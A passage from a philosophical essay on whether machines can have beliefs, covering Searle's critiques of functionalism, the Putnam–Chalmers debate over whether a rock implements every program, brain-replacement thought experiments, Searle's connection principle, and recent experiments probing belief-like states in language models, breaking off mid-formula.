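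Searle put statements about the beliefs of thermostats in the same class. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, thought the important question was how much freedom an observer has in interpreting a machine's states. Programmers can read one state of an isolated computer as a number, a letter or part of a picture. If the machine has sensors and interacts with the world, far fewer readings will make sense of what it does. Searle answered that the amount of freedom is irrelevant and that what matters is whether the system has any intrinsic intentionality for a reading to match.

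Searle is right that having only one sensible reading does not make something a believer. There is only one sensible way to read a tree's rings as a record of its age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age. The example also supports Pylyshyn, however, because the number of rings depends on the tree and not on the person counting them.

Searle then made a much broader claim, that "functional attributions are always observer relative" and that functionalism rests on failing to see this. In 1992 he extended the claim to biology, arguing that the heart pumps blood but has no function apart from the importance we attach to some of its effects. Dennett (1993), in his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objected that on this view an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. If one biologist called an eagle's wings adaptations for flight and another called them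 display racks for feathers, he added, Searle's view would imply that neither was closer to the truth.

Whether the broader claim holds depends on what "function" means. If a function is a purpose, Searle's claim is plausible, although Millikan would reply that a heart's purpose depends on what earlier hearts did, which is a matter of history and not of anyone's opinion. But Lewis defines belief by its causal role, and causal roles do not depend on an observer. For example, whether rain in front of a man's open eyes tends to put him in a certain state does not depend on how anyone interprets him. Searle's objection therefore does not apply to Lewis's kind of functionalism.

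### The wall and the rock

Ten years later, in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued that computation is observer-relative too. He started from Turing's definition of a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer contains no actual 0s and 1s, only voltages that engineers treat as 0 and 1. Writers on the subject had said that a computer could also be made from cats, mice and cheese, or from trained pigeons. Searle noted that nobody says this about carburettors, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, while a computer needs only states to which somebody can assign 0s and 1s.

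Searle concluded that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall must have the same form as the program. If the wall was big enough, he argued, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Putnam had already offered a proof of a similar result in his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. Let s₁ stand for the states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇. Now take a machine that simply alternates between two states, A and B,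 so that in seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. Putnam defined two states of the rock to match:

- the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇;
- the rock is in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

The rock goes through the sequence abababa, as the machine table requires. The same method works for any machine with a finite number of states and no inputs, since an interpreter can match the rock's states to the machine's one after another. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. Putnam, whose machine tables had helped start functionalism, took this as a reason to give up its computational version.

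### Chalmers's answer

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only what the machine does on one occasion, whereas a program also determines what the machine would do on others. He pointed out that a videotape of his life would go through the right sequence of events but could not have gone any other way.

He therefore proposed a stricter condition. A physical system runs a program only if its states correspond to the program's states and it would make every transition in the program, including those that never actually happen. If state P leads to state Q in the program, being in a state that corresponds to P must cause the system to enter a state that corresponds to Q, however it came to be in the first state.

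The rock fails this test in two ways. Its actual changes are unreliable, since slightly different surroundings at 12:03 might have sent it into some state that is neither a nor b. And if the machine's table also includes a transition from state C to state D, but C did not occur in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to C.

Chalmers then partly repaired Putnam's proof. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, which goes through its states reliably whatever happens outside, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Each setting of the dial provides a fresh series of states, which can stand for the parts of the table that did not come up. A rock with a clock and a dial therefore runs every program that takes no inputs. Chalmers concluded that such programs are far too simple to describe a mind, because nothing that happens to the machine affects what it does next.

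Matching a clock's states to those of a program is harder when the program takes inputs, because the clock ticks on regardless of them. But the matching still works for a system that keeps a record of all its inputs. Each possible record is a different physical state, so an interpreter can give it whatever label the program requires at that point. Chalmers imagined one device that answers 0 to everything and another that works out whether a number is prime and then answers 0 in either case. If the first device has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also counts as running the second device's program, although it never does any arithmetic. The states of Block's lookup table can be labelled in the same way, because each one reflects only the conversation so far.

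Chalmers's remedy was to describe a program's state as a list of values, one for each part, and to require each part to correspond to a different region of the physical system. He called such a program a combinatorial-state automaton. Its rules determine each part's next value from the present values of the parts and the input. A system that runs it must have parts that can vary independently and affect one another as the rules require.

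### Sixteen transitions

A simple umbrella stand shows how much this condition demands. The stand has a rain sensor, which gives an input of 1 when it is wet and 0 when it is dry, and three parts with two values each:

- x takes the value of the input;
- y, a switch for offering umbrellas, keeps the value it has;
- z, which raises a motorised arm, becomes 1 if x and y were both 1, and otherwise becomes 0.

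Three parts with two values each have eight possible states, and each state can occur with either input. That makes 16 transitions, all of which must hold. The table shows each state as the values of x, y and z, in that order.

| Present state | Next state if dry | Next state if wet |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 100 |
| 001 | 000 | 100 |
| 010 | 010 | 110 |
| 011 | 010 | 110 |
| 100 | 000 | 100 |
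| 101 | 000 | 100 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 011 | 111 |

Suppose the stand starts in state 010 and its sensor is dry for one step, wet for two and dry for two more. The stand goes through 010, 010, 110, 111, 011 and 010, raising its arm shortly after the rain begins. This run uses five of the sixteen transitions.

An interpreter watching a wall on the same afternoon can assign these same six labels to six successive states of the wall. The labels fit all five transitions that occurred but don't cover the other eleven. Eight of those concern what happens when y is 0. If the stand's owner turns the switch off, the arm will stay down in the rain. Nobody can make the same change to the wall, because no part of the wall is y.

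A wall is unlikely to meet the condition by luck. Each of the sixteen transitions could lead to any of eight states, so if the outcomes were random, a given labelling would have a 1 in 8¹⁶ chance of getting them all right, or about 1 in 281 trillion. An interpreter could improve the odds by trying many ways of dividing the wall into parts, and Chalmers accepts that most things run some very simple programs. But a wall has practically no chance of running a complex program by luck. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), Chalmers considers a machine with 1,000 parts that have ten possible values each. It has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ transitions, each with at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

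Chalmers admitted that his definition still has faults. A system could meet it trivially if every part kept a record of every other part's history. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after a hundred steps, so the system would soon outgrow the known universe. Although no such system could exist in practice, he thought that a good definition would exclude it in principle too. The definition may also be too strict, since real computers can move a value from one region of memory to another. *Computational Implementation* (2016) offers a rival definition, on which a system runs a program if the program accurately describes how the system reliably changes from state to state. A wall does not run WordStar on this definition either, because WordStar does not accurately describe how the wall changes.

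Other critics asked why transitions that never happen should matter. According to Chalmers, Maudlin wondered whether blocking a connection in a currently idle part of the system could remove a conscious experience. It is hard to see how it could, yet the block would change which program the system was running. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argued that over a limited time every open system at least goes through the trace of a program's run, the series of states that actually occurs. If going through the trace were enough for a mind, rocks would again be candidates for having one.

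This is a hard problem for theories of feeling, because a pain seems to depend on what is happening now. It is much less of a problem for belief, because Lewis's definition already includes what a person would do in circumstances that never arise.

### What is left to the observer

Searle had expected such a reply. He granted in his address that a tighter definition that mentioned causal relations among a program's states could probably exclude the wall. But he thought it would not help, because nothing would be a computation until somebody interpreted it as one. In the same way, explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but the objects would not function as chairs unless somebody used or regarded them as chairs.

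An observer does have some choice about which computation a system performs. Suppose an electrical gate outputs 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts stands for 1 and 4 volts for 0, the gate computes "and", since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the labels are swapped, it computes "or". Nothing about the gate makes one description better than the other. Oron Shagrir argues that a single system might even run several complex programs at once and so possess several minds, which he regards as a problem for the view that the right program is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts the possibility. He thinks the Chinese room contains two causal systems, the man's brain and the marks on his papers, and that we should expect a mind for each.

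The gate, however, gives the same voltages under both descriptions. The umbrella stand leaves even less room for interpretation, because its input is rain and its output is the movement of an arm. Relabelling its states won't make it offer umbrellas only in dry weather. A functionalist can simply say which states cause which, without mentioning 0s, 1s or computation.

Searle replied to this argument, too, that a physical state is computational only relative to a role we assign it. But he also allowed that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a running program. A functionalist about belief needs only that pattern, whether or not we call it "computation", provided it includes the transitions that would have happened under other conditions as well as those that did happen.

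Searle also objected that a program adds no causal powers to the machine that runs it. We may explain a computer's response to a key by saying that it was running the text editor vi and not emacs. In his view, the circuits do all the causing, and we learn from the explanation only that somebody set them up in a certain way. That is true, but it is no reason to doubt that the machine has the higher-level states. Nerve cells do all the causing when a belief moves an arm, and Searle did not conclude that beliefs do nothing. Functionalists' replies about role and realizer apply equally to both cases.

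### Causation from below in a computer

Chalmers objects that Searle's argument from syntax confuses a program with its implementation. When a computer runs a program, voltages in its circuits causally affect one another, much as nerve cells do.

Suppose that the umbrella stand stores the value of x as an electric charge made up of a very large number of electrons. No single electron has the value 1. The memory cell as a whole has that value because of what the electrons are doing, and the cell's state then helps to raise the arm. Searle explained liquidity in the same way. If the three rules for x, y and z were only written on a card in a drawer, they would not cause anything.

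So a running program has bottom-up causation, but so does a pot of boiling water, and Searle asked for more than that. He demanded that the small-scale processes produce a belief, and an electric charge is not obviously a belief. The example does not settle whether the right causal role would make it one, but it narrows the disagreement, because Searle cannot fairly say that a running computer has only syntax. He has to say instead that its lower-level processes are of the wrong kind.

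Chalmers tried to show that having a mind depends on the pattern in which a system's parts interact, whatever kind of parts they are. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern, such as stretching the system or replacing a small part with another that does the same job. Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane can keep its whole pattern of interactions on the ground, where it is not flying. If engineers gradually replaced a digestive system with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same way, it would stop breaking down food. Chalmers can therefore agree with Searle that simulated storms are not wet, while holding that the mind is an exception.

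Harnad (2012) argued in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. The way ordinary computers work gives this some support. Nerve cells act on one another directly, but a computer simulating them usually has a processor that fetches each value from memory, calculates a new one and writes it back, so the simulated cells affect each other only through the processor. Chalmers would reply that they still affect each other, because changing one value would change the rest as the rules require. His definition allows any physical link between the parts, so whether the simulation has the same causal structure as the nerve cells depends on how much of the route from one part to another we count as part of that structure.

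Chalmers relied on Lewis's definition of belief by its causal role. If that definition is right, two systems with the same pattern of interactions have the same beliefs, except where the content of those beliefs depends on the systems' surroundings. Searle doesn't accept the definition, so persuading him would take a different argument.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Pylyshyn imagined a patient whose nerve cells surgeons replace one at a time, like Otto's, but with silicon chips. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the patient might go on talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by the words, which would become mere noises that the circuits produced. He intended this to sound absurd.

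In 1992 Searle told a version of the story himself. Doctors treat a patient who is going blind by putting chips into her visual cortex, and they continue until chips have replaced her whole brain. As Dennett quotes him, Searle described three possible results:

- Her thoughts, experiences and memories continue as before.
- Her conscious experience shrinks to nothing while her behaviour stays the same. She is blind, but to her amazement she hears her own voice say that it sees a red object.
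- Her mental life continues, but she gradually loses the ability to act. The doctors think she is dying, and she can't tell them otherwise.

Searle regarded the first result as logically possible but empirically absurd. The third is not relevant here, because chips that paralyse the patient do not have the same outputs as the cells they replaced. Searle said that in the second case the chips had copied the brain's inputs and outputs but not its power to produce conscious states. Dennett objected that the story does not show this. The chips might have produced a new consciousness that uses the patient's name and memories while the old one fades, and neither the patient nor the doctors could tell.

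The second case also conflicts with Searle's own principle that processes in the brain cause every mental state. The patient's amazement is new, so something must have caused it. The chips cannot have caused it if they produce no mental states. Her remaining nerve cells cannot have caused it either, because they receive the same signals, and so behave the same way, as they would if she could see. Searle would have done better to say that her beliefs and experiences fade without her noticing, which is closer to Pylyshyn's story.

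Chalmers argued that this is not credible either. His argument concerns conscious experience, since he thought the case of belief was already settled:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same causal organisation but different experiences, because one consists of nerve cells and the other of silicon.
2. Surgeons could turn the first into the second by small replacements. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences.
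3. The surgeons put both versions of the differing part, the neural one and the silicon one, into the same head, with a switch between them.
4. When they flip the switch, the person's experience changes, perhaps from red to blue.
5. Both versions send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so nothing else in its workings changes. The person cannot remark on the difference, or even form a thought about it that affects anything.
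6. It is absurd that experiences could dance back and forth like this without the person noticing, so the supposition in the first step is false.

The last step depends on intuition. People often miss large changes in what they see that they could have noticed by paying attention, but here no amount of attention would help. Chalmers assumes that a person whose experience changes can at least potentially notice in a way that has effects. He also thinks we should define noticing by its causal role. Searle rejects definitions of that kind for mental states in general, so he could accept the fifth step and say that the person's mental life changes although everything she says stays the same. This position is consistent, but it implies that she could be completely wrong about her own present experience with no fault in her reasoning, which is hard to accept for someone who insists on the first-person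 point of view.

The same switch can test Searle's view of belief. Suppose that a woman has the belief that it is raining when her neural circuit is in use, but loses it when the silicon one is. Either way, she looks for her umbrella, expects wet streets and argues with anyone who says it is dry. A functionalist will find nothing missing when the silicon is in use. Searle could say that the belief is missing, but in this case he can describe what she has lost only by repeating that the right kind of cause is absent. The functionalist's intuition seems better here, at least if we set aside what she feels.

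### Whether the material matters

All these stories assume that a chip can affect neighbouring cells in every way a nerve cell does. Nerve cells turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, and they respond to hormones, drugs and alcohol. A patient whose chips copied only the electrical signals would not behave as people normally do after a few glasses of wine. Pelczar reports that Rosa Cao (2022) defends the view that only biological material can carry out the functions that some mental properties require. If so, the replacement argument describes something that cannot happen, because nobody could build the chips. But a functionalist could still say that function is what matters, and that silicon happens to perform these functions badly.

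Block, in work from 2025 that Pelczar cites, holds that biology contributes something to the mind, or at least to consciousness, that is not a matter of function. On this view, which Pelczar calls organicism, a silicon brain could carry out exactly the same processing as a human one and still lack a conscious mind. Block pointed out in 2022 that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and he thought it foolish to suppose that this is unimportant. His point is a good reason for caution, but it cannot show which feature matters, because these systems also share other features, such as containing a lot of water and having grown from single cells.

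The replacement argument applies only to systems that share the brain's causal organisation in fine detail, and no series of like-for-like replacements would turn a human brain into a present language model. If the argument works, it shows that being made of silicon doesn't rule out belief, but not that a language model believes anything. For that, the model's own states would need enough of the connections in Lewis's much coarser theory.

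## Whether belief requires consciousness

If the woman with the silicon circuit has lost a belief but behaves as before, Searle needs to say what is missing, and the obvious candidate is some form of consciousness. Searle's *Consciousness* (2000) defines consciousness as "inner, qualitative, subjective states and processes of sentience or awareness". It begins when we wake from dreamless sleep and lasts until we fall into dreamless sleep again, and it includes dreams.

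The demand for the right kind of cause is easy to understand for experiences. Somebody could program a machine to wince and cry out, and most people would want to know more before deciding that it was in pain. Belief is different because it is mostly unconscious. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that she has a sister, although she is aware of nothing. Many functionalists therefore think that their theory can explain belief, even though they admit that it cannot explain consciousness. If they are right, Searle's demand applies only to experiences, and a machine that felt nothing could still believe that it was raining.

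To extend the demand to belief, Searle had to connect belief with consciousness. In 1979 he wrote that he thought only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states. He said then that he did not know how to demonstrate this, but by 1990 he had an argument for it.

### The connection principle

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, called his thesis the connection principle. It holds that any unconscious state with intentionality must be one that could, in principle, be conscious. Let I(s) mean that state s has intrinsic intentionality, and C(s) that s is conscious. The principle is then:

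∀s (I(s) → ◇C(s))

The diamond means "it is possible in principle that". Without it, the formula would imply that the sleeping woman has no beliefs.

Searle compared his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with the myelin in his brain, the fatty coating on nerve fibres. He was seldom conscious of the belief and never of the myelin, and he assumed that his mental life depended on both. He wanted to know why only the belief is a mental state.

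Searle's answer relies on what he called aspectual shape. People always think of a thing under some aspects and not others. A man who has never heard of H₂O may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Someone can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without believing that the tallest iron structure built in France before 1900 is in the French capital, even though these are the same tower and city. Searle held that the aspect is part of what makes a belief the belief it is, and that it must matter to the believer.

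He set out the argument in six steps in 1990 and in seven in his 1992 book. The later version, slightly reworded, is:

1. Some states have intrinsic intentionality, while others only behave as if they had it.
2. Unconscious beliefs have intrinsic intentionality.
3. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape.
4. Facts about behaviour or nerve cells do not constitute an aspectual shape.
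5. While a belief is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about nerve cells.
6. Therefore an unconscious belief has its aspectual shape only because it is a possible conscious thought.
7. Therefore an unconscious belief is a state of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts with that aspectual shape.

The first step of Searle's argument excludes cases like water running downhill, which we can describe as "looking for" the easiest route. The second step includes unconscious beliefs, because we mean it literally when we say that a sleeping man believes Denver is the capital of Colorado. Some fact about him must therefore make it true, and that fact has to explain the belief's aspectual shape. Steps 4 and 5 then produce an apparent contradiction, because the belief has an aspect but nothing in the sleeper at the time seems able to constitute that aspect. Searle's solution is that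 the aspect belongs to the conscious thoughts that the man's brain could produce.

In the last step, Searle explained what "could" means. Brain damage or repression may prevent a belief from ever becoming conscious, but the brain state still has the power to cause the conscious thought. Searle compared this to poison, which is still poisonous while it sits in a bottle and harms nobody. Ryle had also treated beliefs as tendencies, but as tendencies to behave in certain ways. Searle found it ironic that he had ended up with a similar account, since philosophers had introduced such accounts to avoid talking about consciousness.

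If the principle is true, a machine that could never be conscious has no beliefs, however well its states fill the causal roles of beliefs. But the principle does not settle which machines could be conscious, so Searle still needs a separate reason to think that running a program is not enough for consciousness.

### What gives a belief its aspect

Searle's argument depends mostly on the claim that behaviour and nerve cells cannot constitute an aspect. Suppose a thirsty boy who knows no chemistry finds two bottles, one labelled "water" and the other "H₂O", and drinks only from the one labelled "water". Searle would say that this behaviour does not make the boy's desire a desire for water rather than for H₂O, because we still have to know what he means by the two labels. Nor would a perfect brain scanner help. We could learn that a certain pattern of firing goes with the desire for water,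 but we would be inferring the aspect from the pattern, and a description of the pattern would not itself include any aspect.

Functionalists can explain the boy's choice without mentioning consciousness. His desire for water is connected with taps, rain and the word "water", but not with the label "H₂O". If he learns some chemistry, he will acquire the missing connection and drink from either bottle. Fodor's language of thought would explain the case in more detail. The boy would have an inner symbol for water but no inner sentence that means "water is H₂O". Block's *Consciousness and accessibility* (1990), a commentary published with Searle's article, named this as the main reply open to cognitive scientists, although Block himself argued differently.

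Searle answers this question by discussing an "intentional zombie", a creature that is never conscious but supposedly has beliefs and desires. Block had asked why there could not be one, and Searle replied with an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a stage in the life of a rabbit. Quine argued that someone translating an unknown language could therefore take the same word to mean "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" and, by adjusting the rest of the translation, fit everything the speakers ever said. Searle concluded that there is no fact about which of these a zombie means. Without such a fact, the zombie's state has no aspect and therefore no intentionality. He thought conscious people escape the problem because their thoughts, at least sometimes, have definite meanings. *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?*, a study of Freud and Searle, defends him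 on this point, holding that Quine's argument defeats accounts of content based on behaviour or on the brain.

Quine's puzzle is a real difficulty for functionalists, and for the causal theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, since rabbits and rabbit stages always cause the same things. But Searle also has to explain how consciousness solves it. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore object that he does not explain this and relies only on his failure to think of any other difference between real and apparent intentionality. They add that, for all he says, the difference might be relative humidity or the time of day. Their objection seems right. A woman who consciously thinks about a rabbit may be certain that she does not mean a rabbit stage, but it is hard to find anything in how the thought feels that would rule that out.

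Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, found a gap even for readers who accept all this about aspects. Searle holds that nerve cells cause every mental state. So when the woman consciously thinks that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, her nerve cells are enough to give the thought its aspect. Ludwig asked why they could not do the same while she is asleep. There are three things Searle might mean:

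- Nobody can deduce an aspect from a description of nerve cells. This is equally true of conscious thoughts, and it does not stop nerve cells from causing the aspect in both cases.
- Nerve cells cannot cause an aspect at all. Conscious thoughts would then have none either, which Searle denies.
- Nerve cells can cause an aspect only when the thought is conscious. This assumes what he set out to prove.

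Searle had replied to similar objections in 1990 that when a state is completely unconscious, no aspect is "manifest, so to speak, then and there". He also described his argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative". Ludwig's objection does seem to show that the argument is not a proof, but it does not show that the principle is false, and Ludwig himself accepts it. He thinks the principle could be better defended by asking what makes an unconscious belief one person's rather than another's.

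Searle's view also makes it hard to explain how unconscious beliefs and desires affect behaviour. Suppose the thirsty boy is so absorbed in a conversation that he picks up the bottle labelled "water" without consciously thinking about it. The aspect of his desire explains why he chose that bottle. But if the aspect exists only in conscious thoughts he might have had but didn't, it is hard to see how it could have affected his choice. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) argues that Searle has in effect admitted that unconscious states lack the aspect they need to explain behaviour. Prata's *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente* (2022) likewise finds Searle's view incompatible with unconscious mental causes.

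Searle could answer that the brain state that would have caused the conscious thought also moved the boy's hand. This answer is sensible, but it helps his opponents because it implies that something in the boy's brain can distinguish "water" from "H₂O" and act on the difference without becoming conscious. Functionalists say the same about beliefs and desires in general.

### What could become conscious

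Searle also raised an objection to his own view. He imagined that neuroscientists find a brain state that people have exactly when they want water. They then find people who have this state and look for water, but whose brains are built so that they can never become conscious of wanting it. These people seem to have a desire that could not be conscious. Searle replied that this is still the kind of state that can cause a conscious desire, as it does in everyone else, but something in these people prevents it from doing so.

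Block used an example from English pronunciation to argue against Searle's reply. In some dialects, speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". They seem to follow a rule that words formed from verbs ending in "ng", as "singer" is from "sing", have the soft sound. If someone tells them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call a person who does it a "blinger", with the soft sound, so they cannot just have memorised a list. Hardly any of them could state the rule. The rule is a typical example of what Searle calls the deep unconscious, supposed mental states that could not become conscious even in principle. Searle holds that no such states exist.

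Block then imagined the More Conscious People, who have the same brain state as we do when they apply the rule but are conscious of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, our own brain state can cause consciousness of the rule, and something in us blocks it. The rule would then be a real mental state in us after all. The same argument would apply to any unconscious rule or inference a psychologist proposed.

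Searle could object that the More Conscious People have machinery that we lack, but we also have machinery that the people with the blocked desire lack. He needs a sense of "could become conscious" that applies to their desire for water but not to our rule about "singer", and describing the desire as blocked does not provide one. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point with an imaginary pill that lets people observe the mental processes by which they use grammar. Linguists who think these processes are unconscious have no reason to deny that such a pill is possible.

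Fodor and Lepore also question whether the very same state must be able to become conscious, and they doubt that it always can. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, she can often guess its first letter and number of syllables but cannot say it. Once she consciously remembers the word, the state has very different effects. If a state's effects help determine what kind of state it is, the unconscious state may not have survived the change. This objection is less serious, because Searle's last step requires only that the unconscious state can cause a conscious thought, not that it can become one.

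Searle accepted that his principle would change psychology. Researchers on vision and language often explain what people do by rules or inferences that nobody could become aware of. He proposed replacing each of these explanations with two others, one about the brain and one about function. Biologists no longer say that a plant turns towards the sun because it wants light. They say that chemical processes make its stem bend, and that plants that bent this way were more likely to survive. Similarly, Searle would say that nerve cells, not a rule, cause the pattern in how people pronounce "singer" and "finger", that the pattern serves some purpose in their lives, and that the rule only describes it.

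This hardly affects ordinary beliefs. People can easily become conscious of their beliefs about rain, sisters and the Eiffel Tower, and few would have called a rule of pronunciation a belief anyway.

Block also objected that "conscious" has more than one meaning. A state may be conscious in the sense that a person can use it in reasoning and report it, or in the sense that there is something it is like to be in it. Block thought the principle would be implausible if Searle meant the first sense, because two states could be exactly alike except that only one was connected to speech, and nobody would care about a definition of "mental" that included only that one. A machine could also have states that are conscious in this sense without feeling anything.

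Searle may have meant that there is something it is like to be in a state of belief. If so, Block asked, how could he know that the states he rejects lack this? In one experiment, people wore headphones that played a different programme to each ear, and they attended to only one. They could report little about the other programme beyond such things as whether the speaker was a man or a woman, yet its content influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. Perhaps there was something it was like for part of the mind to understand the unattended programme, although the part that makes reports had no information about it. Block gave the more familiar example of a driver who arrives at work and remembers nothing of the trip.

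Searle answered that he recognised no "access" sense of the word. He said that the driver is conscious of the road but pays it little attention, and that a totally unconscious driver would crash. This is plausible about the driver, and it shows that Searle means felt awareness. It also makes his principle harder to apply, because a person may fail to report a state that is conscious.

### Believers that feel nothing

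Fodor and Lepore point out that most psychology can be neutral about intentional zombies, creatures that have beliefs but no consciousness, because the unconscious states that psychologists discuss belong to people and animals that are conscious at least some of the time. They even find it plausible that a creature with no consciousness at all could not have beliefs, though they think neither Searle nor anyone else has explained why. The question is harder to avoid in current disputes about machines, because a language model that isn't conscious could have beliefs only if intentional zombies are possible.

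The British neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a current form of biological naturalism. He thinks that consciousness probably depends on features of living things, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. He also separates consciousness from intelligence, so on his view machines could become much more capable without beginning to feel anything. His view of consciousness does not settle whether a machine could have beliefs, since someone could accept it and still hold Lewis's theory of belief. It would count against machine belief only if combined with something like the connection principle.

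Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend the opposite combination, that language models may have beliefs but we should be much more cautious about calling them conscious. (Two of the four authors work at Google.) They argue that some mental states require more of a system than others. Belief and desire are metaphysically undemanding, at least on some plausible theories. Fodor's, for example, requires only an inner state with the right content and causal powers. Consciousness, moral agency and imaginative creativity are more demanding because they seem to require a richly integrated mind, and consciousness also requires subjective experience.

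The evidence also differs. A model's statement that it feels pain is weak evidence that it does, because its training text contained many such statements by people, which is enough to explain why it produces them. Grzankowski and colleagues do not think that training explains away reasoning in the same way. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logical task, and a system might learn logic by learning to predict such words.

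Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim that Fodor's theory is a complete account of human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotion. They call a state that meets his conditions an "F-belief" and argue that it is a real mental state, though simpler than human belief. They also give some weight to how readily people talk about what chatbots believe. That seems weak evidence, because people talk just as readily about chatbots' feelings, and Grzankowski and colleagues treat that talk with much more caution. Their case depends on the claim that belief requires less than feeling does.

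Searle would deny that an F-belief in an unconscious machine is mental, and would class it with water that "looks for" a way downhill. This, like his comparison with hurricanes, is unfair to a system whose states respond to evidence and guide what it does. Still, calling these states F-beliefs does not prove that they are beliefs in the human sense. Anyone who thinks that beliefs must be able to become conscious can accept that F-beliefs exist but deny that they are beliefs.

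If the nurse's robot isn't conscious, the three views differ on whether it believes the pills were in the drawer. In Searle's view it doesn't, while Grzankowski and colleagues could credit it with an F-belief. In Schwitzgebel's view it is an in-between case, because the robot asks who moved the pills but feels no surprise.

A consciousness requirement would also change what tests of the robot could show. An engineer might trace the state that records where the pills are, show that it responds to evidence, and change the robot's behaviour by altering that state. Enough results of this kind would establish that the robot has the belief on Lewis's theory, but on Searle's they would leave the question open until somebody found out whether the robot could be conscious.

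## What experiments on language models show about belief

Researchers have traced internal states in language models and changed the models' answers by altering those states, as the engineer might do with the nurse's robot. A language model represents each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) as a vector and passes the vectors through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network transforms the result. The model uses the last token's final vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. A program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

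The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and they last only while the model is working. The weights are the permanent numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what each layer does. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as the colour of a piece on a game board. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights might hold something like the beliefs people have without thinking about them, while its activations are more like the beliefs people have in mind.

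### Evidence and inference

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people believe something only if they are able to give it up when they meet strong evidence against it. This requirement seems to exclude language models, because conversations do not change their weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the text of a conversation changes the model's activations. If a user writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model can use the new day in its later answers. It loses this information when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

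Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The models received only the sequences, but their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, much as an ideal observer would calculate it.

Beliefs also have to produce other beliefs. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answered particular questions. They found that it combined separately stored facts, as a person might to work out the capital of the state that contains a certain city. Many of the same internal features responded to a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese. This fits Searle's observation that people can express one belief in many languages.

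Researchers found that earlier models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A. A person who learns that the mayor is Ms Ortiz normally also knows that Ms Ortiz is the mayor. Lewis asked only for a near fit, so this gap counts against the models having beliefs but doesn't rule it out.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

If a model has a definite degree of belief about something, its answers should reflect that belief however people word the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case turned on one unknown fact:

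- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and diabetes;
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given what another player knows;
- whether one version of a social science experiment produced a higher average result than another, given a description of both.

Each model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, and the model had to answer with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely" or a range of percentages. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used four thresholds for acting, each worded in three ways, as a rule, as a bet and as a pair of costs.

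Suppose a bet wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain from accepting is:

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

The bet has a positive expected value whenever p is above 20%, so a model that puts the probability at 30% should accept it. The model should also screen the patient if the rule is to screen at 20% or more, or if missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.

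Smolin and Wilder then supposed that all 16 answers depend on one hidden number, z, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they used the formula:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b ln(z / (1 − z)), with b > 0

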